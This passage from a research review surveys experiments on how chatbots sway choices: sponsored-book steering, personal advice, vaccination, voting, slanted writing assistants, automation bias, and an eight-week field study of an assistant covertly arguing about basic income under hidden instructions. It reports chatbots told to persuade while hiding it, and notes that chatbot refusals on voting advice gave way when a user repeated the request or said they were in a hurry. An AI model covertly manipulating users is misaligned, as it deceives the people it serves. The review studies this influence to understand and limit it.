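| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
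| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbots had a large effect only when the researchers told them to persuade, and talking to one made little difference otherwise. The persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about others, and they often added warnings about the others. Conversations with more of these warnings were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book, though the models may have given more warnings to people who were easier to steer.

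The labels may have helped a little. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the standard errors imply an interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers tested the labels a few weeks after the unlabelled version, with a new group of people.

Participants could afterwards swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created real interest, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money more often. But most people in every group took the dollar, although the catalogue's books cost $7.40 on average. They probably cared little about the book they had picked, which would have made their choice easier to influence. The result may not hold for decisions that matter more to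 people, such as buying a laptop or choosing a pension.

When participants learned which books the researchers had sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and about 1 point in the search group. A shop that steers customers with a persuasive chatbot could therefore lose some goodwill if they find out.

### Following personal advice

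People also act on advice they have asked for. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

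Giving GPT-4o details about the person raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had done what the chatbot suggested. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't become more careful when more is at stake. However, high-stakes advice isn't always risky; it could include seeing a doctor. A second model also screened GPT-4o's replies and replaced any that looked harmful. A later inspection found that about one reply in a thousand had been potentially harmful.

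The 75.6% is self-reported and includes some people who would have done the same thing anyway, so it doesn't measure how many people acted because of the AI. The comparison with the control group doesn't establish that number either, because advice about a hobby may be easier to forget than advice about a job.

The advice did not improve people's wellbeing more than a chat about hobbies did. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had been thinking about the problem. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the people who acted may already have been more motivated. Symptoms of anxiety or depression worsened in 6% to 8% of people in each group, with no sign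 that advice about a problem made this more or less likely. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

### Vaccination

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* tested whether a chatbot could persuade parents in China to have their daughters vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. Most families there pay for the vaccine themselves. The trial randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents, either to use the chatbot for two weeks or to receive the usual care.

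In those two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. That is about one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents. The share who consulted a health professional about the vaccine also rose, from 17.6% to 49.1%. The control group received no extra attention, so leaflets or calls from a nurse might have achieved some of the same gain.

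*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* describes a trial that compared two chatbots among 374 Hong Kong residents aged 65 or over. Both chatbots provided information, but only one tailored its material and used AI to answer questions. More people in that chatbot's group got the pneumococcal vaccine, which is free for them.

Health chatbots can also make people less inclined to follow a doctor's advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that offered some patients a chatbot, which 17% of them used. Patients with access were less satisfied with their care, found communication with their doctor less smooth, and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. Whether this harmed them depends on how good the doctors' advice was.

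### Voting

Before the 2024 US election, talking to a chatbot that supported their own candidate made people slightly more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points and Harris supporters' by 2.4 points, according to the supplement to the election study by Lin and colleagues. Talking to the other side's chatbot had no detectable effect. This resembles the petition result, in which action came mainly from people who already agreed. But in Canada the chatbots did not reliably increase supporters' intention to vote, and in Poland they did so for only one of the two candidates.

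Giving people information may not be enough to change their vote. Macdonald (2026) describes experiments in which nearly 2,900 young Americans without a party used a neutral chatbot to learn where the parties stood. Their knowledge of the issues they cared about improved by about 13 percentage points, but the chatbot had little effect on how they intended to vote.

Intentions are also a poor measure of votes, and turnout is hard to change. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points. Campaigns have since begun using AI to hold text conversations. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, one firm messaged more than a million voters before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and had just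 over 10,000 conversations. The candidate it supported won easily, but that doesn't show how many votes the conversations added. If 1% of the people texted have a conversation, the conversations would have to raise that group's turnout by 25 points to raise turnout among everyone texted by 0.25 points.

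## How do an AI's biases pass into people's decisions when it only advises?

The chatbots that collected signatures and donations had instructions to persuade. An AI system can also change people's decisions when it is only meant to explain an issue, finish a sentence or recommend a job applicant. In experiments, people who used a biased or mistaken system often showed the same bias or made the same mistake, and some continued to do so after they stopped using it.

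### Political advice with a slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans discuss politics with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal slant for some participants and a conservative slant for others, while a control group used it without a slant. The researchers did not tell participants that the model might be biased.

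In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. They proposed a split, read the model's comments, asked it questions and then made a final decision. The table shows how budget shares changed, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

| | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
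| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8% of the budget towards the other party's usual priorities. Compared with the control group, the changes in education spending were statistically significant for both parties, but some of the smaller changes were not.

The slanted and unslanted models used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasized different themes. The conservative version stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version stressed equality and vulnerable residents.

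In the other task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% began by asking the model what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for its opinion, but participants' views still shifted. On subjects that conservatives usually support, talking to the conservative model instead of the unslanted one multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger conservative shift by about 2.7. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no extra effect, because the unslanted model had already moved both parties toward the liberal position.

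The slants in this experiment were strong. The unslanted model declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political questionnaire, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none. The milder slants of ordinary chatbots would probably have smaller effects. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversations, so the changes may not have lasted.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

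Many people use AI to help them write, and its suggestions can affect their opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw GPT-3's suggestions for continuing their text, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the rest.

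In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction.

Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant's slant appeared more strongly in the posts of people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, but it also appeared in the posts of people who spent four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

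Few people noticed the slant. Only 30% of those whose views the assistant contradicted said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those whose views it supported. People who already share a system's bias are therefore less likely to notice it.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect, because the posts already differed in the first sentence, before arguments could accumulate. People without a firm opinion may also infer one from what they have just written.

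Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues continued this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with two experiments and 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale towards the assistant's position. The suggestions had more effect than a fixed list of arguments, so the presentation of the arguments mattered as well as their content. Attitudes also moved among the 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so reading an opinion while working out what to say may be enough to affect people, even if they don't write it down.

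### Recommending job applicants

Employers often keep a person in charge of hiring decisions so that someone can overrule a biased system. An experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), suggests that this may not protect applicants, because people can adopt the system's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) recounts that participants who chose without AI selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI made recommendations, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

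Real models can have such a bias. *BiasLab* cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening CVs favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases. In *BiasLab*'s own tests, all the models favoured using AI in hiring, so a company that asks one of them whether to adopt such a system is not getting neutral advice.

### Mistakes that outlast the system

People can also learn a system's mistakes and repeat them without its help. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had participants act as clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and was positive if it had more cells of a particular colour. A supposed AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly. It mislabelled the other ten, which all had 40%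 dark cells and 60% light ones.

After this, participants classified more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they were wrong about the 40/60 type.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

The task was easy, since people working alone made few errors. Yet people who had used the AI kept making its mistake after they stopped using it. In the second experiment, they also extended the mistake to five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. On average, they put 2.9 of the five in the category the AI would have suggested, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used it.

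In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. But a user can know that a system makes errors without knowing which recommendations to reject.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to pay full attention again after relying on a machine, or they may have learned the machine's rule. Errors fell a lot in the second experiment, which fits the attention explanation better, but only a little in the third, which fits the learning explanation better. Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts, because the second phase immediately followed the first.

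The participants were students and online volunteers, but something similar may happen to professionals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria, which would be helpful if the criteria were good.

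### How a small bias can grow

If people's judgements train an AI and the AI then influences other people, a bias can go round in a loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran one turn of such a loop:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time.
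2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "sad" for 65.3% of new groups.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and, on average, answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. By the last 50 groups, they answered "sad" 61.4% of the time before seeing what the network had answered.

The network exaggerated the bias because this helped it predict people's answers. Suppose 53% of answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps predict which ones. A network that always answers "sad" will match 53% of the answers, while one that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²). When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it called every group sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias added,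 its bias stayed at 3 points.

A simple calculation shows when such a loop makes a bias grow. Let $b$ be people's bias, in percentage points above the correct 50%. If the network multiplies the bias by $a$, and the next people take on a fraction $t$ of the network's bias, then after one turn

$$b_{\text{new}} = a\,t\,b$$

The network raised the bias from 3.1 points to 15.3, so $a$ was about 5. People's bias ended at 11.4 points, so $t$ was about 0.75. The bias grows if $a$ times $t$ is more than 1 and fades if it is less. The table shows the loop through a second turn, both for this network and for one that copies people's bias without exaggerating it.

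| People's bias (points) | Network copies it ($a$ = 1) | Network exaggerates it ($a$ ≈ 5) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| After one turn | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| After two turns | 1.7 | 37 |

Only the 3.1 and the 11.4 are measurements. In the second turn, the exaggerating network would reach its limit of 50 points by calling every group sad, and people would take on three quarters of that. Real people might stop trusting a network that gave the same answer every time, which would lower $t$. The example also depends on new people and new networks behaving like the first ones.

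The loop did not form when people's answers replaced the network's. After seeing earlier participants' answers, a second group answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, not clearly more often than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and showed no clear change from its starting rate.

An image generator had a similar effect without giving any advice. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants saw three of these pictures at a time for a second and a half. Asked to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from a line-up of six, they chose a White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

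### Trusting machines too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces shows how much people's response to advice depends on believing that it comes from a machine. They told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that people's answers came from an AI. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the adviser disagreed with them.

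| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the network | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Advice from people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

People changed their minds nearly three times as often when the same human answers were labeled as an AI's. This may be reasonable, since a computer might well be better at averaging 12 faces seen for half a second. It becomes a bias when people trust the machine more than its record justifies.

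People can also trust machines too little. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review, reports that people who have seen an AI make a mistake may turn to a human adviser even if the AI usually gives better advice. This tendency is often called algorithm aversion.

Whether people follow an AI too much or too little seems to depend partly on when they first see it make an error. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw a system fail at the start followed it less afterwards, sometimes too little. In their first experiment, they kept the misleading samples out of the first ten so that people would begin by trusting the AI. In their second, participants made the same mistake as the AI more often as the session went on. The kind of task also matters, because people tend to expect machines to be accurate at work that seems objective, such as reading a medical image.

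Aversion also requires people to recognise an error. In the quiz described earlier, people followed Claude less after it had argued against answers they were sure of. Readers can't recognise the slant in a summary of a law they don't know, so they have little reason to become more careful.

### Copying answers without checking

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Some people worked alone and others could consult a chatbot. Participants did not know that the researchers had programmed the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

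Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people consulted the chatbot more than half the time, and those who did adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to about 31% when the advice was faulty. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

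The 80% figure overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused. It covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot. They may have been the least sure of the answer, and some would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the advice did harm.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its faulty answers. People who enjoyed thinking hard, or who were good at solving unfamiliar problems, were less likely to adopt them. The researchers did not assign these traits at random, so the pattern doesn't show that training people to trust AI less would help them avoid faulty answers.

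Copying can also be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose you would solve half of a set of puzzles alone and your chatbot solves 90%. If you can't tell which of its answers are wrong, you will do better by copying them all than by solving the puzzles yourself. Current models rarely fail on short puzzles like these, so participants may have relied on a habit that usually works in an experiment designed to make it fail. The habit is riskier for questions on which models have systematic biases, such as how large a budget should be, and the answers to those questions can sound just as confident.

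### Do labels and warnings help?

Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to remain aware that they may rely on those systems too much. Telling users more about a system is easy, but the evidence that it protects them is mixed.

Labeling text as AI-generated does little by itself to reduce its influence. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that knowing some statements were AI-generated did not change people's overall agreement with them. Labels also did not make political messages less persuasive in the earlier finding. In the experiment with faces, the AI label made the advice more influential, so labels may even do harm where people expect machines to be better.

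Warnings about errors have worked somewhat better. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute repeated the tissue task with different messages at the start. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another read that 80% were correct. Later experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people were wrong about the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

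| Experiment and message | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The two messages in the first experiment describe the same record, so a difference between their effects would be a framing effect. But the experiment had only 175 participants, and the difference was not statistically significant. The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, people who had read the warning did not differ significantly from either those who had never used the AI or the unwarned group, so the warning's benefit in that experiment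 is uncertain.

The Transmitter reports that warning people about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference to the shift in their attitudes. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, a disclaimer like those on popular chatbots did not help either, and about three-quarters of participants called the suggestions balanced.

The results may differ partly because a warning is useful only if people can act on it. Someone classifying tissue can look at the cells again and see that the label is wrong, but someone writing about the death penalty has no correct answer to compare with the suggestions, and may not know which of their thoughts the suggestions prompted.

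Recognising a model's bias did not seem to protect people from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who used a slanted model realised that it was biased, and their opinions and budgets moved about as much as those of the people who did not realise. This comparison is weak because people judged the model after the conversation. The models that slanted their answers most may have been both the easiest to recognise and the most influential, which would hide any benefit of noticing.

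Knowledge of AI looks a little more promising. On conservative subjects, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the slanted models. But the evidence for this from the budget task was weak, and people rated their own knowledge. To find out whether education helps, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group about AI and compare it with an untaught group.

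### Does it help to decide first?

Another possible safeguard is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice. They then have something to compare the advice with, which may protect the current decision. Participants in the experiment with faces always answered first, and they kept their answer about two thirds of the time when the network gave a different one.

Answering before seeing the network's response did not protect people's later judgement, since the rise from 49.9% to 61.4% was in those first answers. Practising alone did not help in the tissue task either. People who had first classified 40 samples without the AI still made its mistake 37% of the time when they then worked with it. A doctor who always writes down a diagnosis before consulting a system could therefore still pick up its bias over time. Occasionally testing doctors without the system, on cases with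 known answers, would help to reveal this.

Explaining how a system reached its recommendation does not reliably stop its biases from passing into people's decisions. Vicente and Matute cite a review of many experiments in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some studies found that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong advice.

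Making the system more accurate has clearer benefits. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5, even though they gave these answers before seeing its estimate. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high pushed people's estimates upwards. The two algorithms influenced people equally by the researchers' measure, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Developers can correct an algorithm like this because they can count the dots, but they have nothing comparable to check against when the advice is about how a mayor should divide a budget.

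## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use?

When people use a chatbot for their own purposes, they rarely talk about politics long enough to be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in *Levers* that the effects they measured could therefore be smaller in ordinary use, since they had paid people to discuss an assigned issue. Velez and colleagues tested this directly in a field experiment. Eight weeks of covert arguments in an everyday assistant moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

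### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez and colleagues built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone version. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined the study. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that participants would get used to it. People who already used another chatbot could import its notes on their preferences.

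The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- 1,422 used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income;
- 1,106 used the ordinary assistant;
- 632 used the ordinary assistant and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The assistant had hidden instructions to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced.

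The table shows how far each method moved people towards the side the AI argued for, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Yes-or-no support (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The 1-point change in support can't be distinguished from zero. The change in attitude was significant on the preregistered one-sided test, which counts only movement in the intended direction (p = 0.025), but its confidence interval also reaches zero. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no clear sign that one was building up. Because the final effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

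### Why the covert arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of their conversations. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it fits into everyday talk about money and work. Other political subjects would have offered fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

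Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, however. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect across the group would have been

$$0.51 \times 0.36 \approx 0.18$$

standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who heard the arguments moved by 0.068 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.136). This is slightly more than the 0.057 calculated earlier, which also counted people whose assistant mentioned basic income without arguing for the assigned side.

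One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Another is the delay before the final survey. People rated their views immediately after the open chat, but might have heard a covert argument weeks before the survey. The estimated effect of hearing the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the survey, and 0.087 among those who had one within a week. The effect may therefore fade within days, although people who discussed money just before the survey could differ from the rest.

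Hearing more arguments from the assistant did not seem to change people's opinions more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities they would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, 2.4 times the average of 0.8 in the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Both averages are too low to show much about the effect of dozens of such conversations.

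### When people do discuss the subject

Hidden instructions had a larger effect when the researchers chose the topic. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the same assistant. It had instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and to give the other half a balanced account. The first group's attitudes were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable (interval 0.095 to 0.240). The difference fell to about 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero, nine weeks after the instructions ended.

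The assistant also had more freedom to persuade in this test. Its instructions were to leave out the harms of social media unless the user raised them, and to search the web for evidence of benefits. The researchers had not registered the test in advance, but it suggests that a company could have more influence by slanting answers on a subject its users already ask about than by steering conversations towards a new one.

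Some people noticed the covert arguments about basic income. The covert group rated their assistant 0.12 standard deviations higher for bias and 0.13 higher for trying to persuade than users of the ordinary assistant did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, but they were being paid to use it. After the open conversation, ratings for trying to persuade were 1.55 standard deviations higher than after a neutral chat, so a company that argued more forcefully would have more trouble hiding it.

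### How often people ask about politics

Politics is a small part of most people's chatbot use, but its share rises sharply near an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that on Election Day, about 10% of conversations touched on those broader topics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting.

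Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of conversations in the September sample. This was roughly 25 conversations, so the exact share is uncertain. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that nearly half of political conversations in April and May 2026 produced an explanation, while only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

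Logs from other chatbots also show mostly practical use. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. People asked for information or help with documents far more often than they expressed an opinion. The definition of politics was broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency. The collections are unrepresentative because they come from people who agreed to release their conversations, shared them publicly or used a site for comparing models.

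The share of chatbot conversations that concern an election can be much smaller than the share of users who ask about it. If each user had 200 conversations during a campaign and asked about the election in one of them, only 0.5% of conversations would concern it. In Britain, the campaign group CARE (2026) cites research by the government's AI Security Institute in which about 13% of eligible voters had sought AI advice on how to vote in the 2024 general election. That figure may include people who only looked up a fact about a candidate.

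Some voters ask AI whom to choose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options in a mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a city councillor, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election.

Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these, and the earlier experiments suggest that chatbots are more persuasive when people know less. People may therefore be asking for advice most often where a slanted answer would influence them most.

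### Are the answers accurate?

A chatbot can also affect an election by giving a voter the wrong deadline, without changing their opinion. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

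The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the developer interface with answers from the website and found them similar.

NPR also asked five chatbots for voting advice in New York races, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five refused at first. When NPR said the voter was in a hurry, or asked again, four gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who matched their stated views. None gave the independent a list. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to elicit such answers, and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way.

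Other tests used different questions, so their error rates are not comparable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained at least one factual error. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

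Researchers have had better results with chatbots that draw on a reliable source. In an experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, a chatbot that answered questions about ballot measures improved people's accuracy on in-depth questions by 18% compared with a traditional voter guide. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI guide built on nonpartisan data. Those who used the guide chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences than did people who used their usual sources. Some of AI's influence on votes may therefore help people vote for what they already want.

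### From small effects to votes

Whether a small effect matters depends on how many people it reaches. A rough estimate of the votes gained is

$$G = V \times r \times d \times e$$

where $V$ is the number of voters, $r$ is the share who use the slanted chatbot, $d$ is the share of those users who don't already support the side it favours, and $e$ is the share of them it wins over. The experiment measured $e$ mostly among people who disagreed with the chatbot. A company pushing everyone in one direction would reach many people who already agreed, which is why the formula includes $d$.

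The table compares two cases in a hypothetical election with 10 million voters, where half the chatbot's users already support the side it favours. In one, a quarter of voters use the chatbot and it makes covert arguments to them. In the other, it gives slanted answers to the 5% of voters who ask it for advice. The 5% is an assumption, which would be right if a fifth of voters asked AI for advice and a quarter of those used this chatbot.

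| Scenario | Voters reached | Share won over | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert arguments | 25% | 1% | 12,500 |
| Adviser as persuasive as the open conversation | 5% | 21% | 52,500 |
| Adviser a tenth as persuasive | 5% | 2.1% | 5,250 |

Based on the experiment's interval, the effect of the covert arguments could range from a loss of 20,000 votes to a gain of about 46,000. The adviser's effect is just as uncertain, because nobody has measured how far a slanted answer moves someone who asked for help with a real vote. The 21% figure comes from a conversation devoted to persuasion, with opinions measured immediately afterwards. It may be more accurate for an obscure ballot measure than for a presidential race, where chatbots changed few people's voting plans. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 52,500 switches would change it by 105,000, about 1% of all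 votes cast.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots can't force their users into a political argument. They expect covert effects to be even smaller on an issue more polarised than basic income. Paying people to converse and suggesting economic topics also gave the assistant more openings than it would normally have.

Other features of the experiment may have made its estimate of the effect too low. The researchers gave the models restrained instructions and did not train them to persuade. In *Levers*, such training added several points to the effect of some models. Participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive material. A company could also choose a subject that comes up more often, favouring one side whenever users asked about an election, or shift its answers on many subjects slightly to the left or right.

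Outsiders would have a better chance of catching a broad slant, because they could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and compare the answers. They may find it harder to tell who caused a change. Bot Mutiny notes that campaigns and influence operations already write web pages for chatbots to repeat, which could slant an answer without anyone at the AI company changing the chatbot's instructions.
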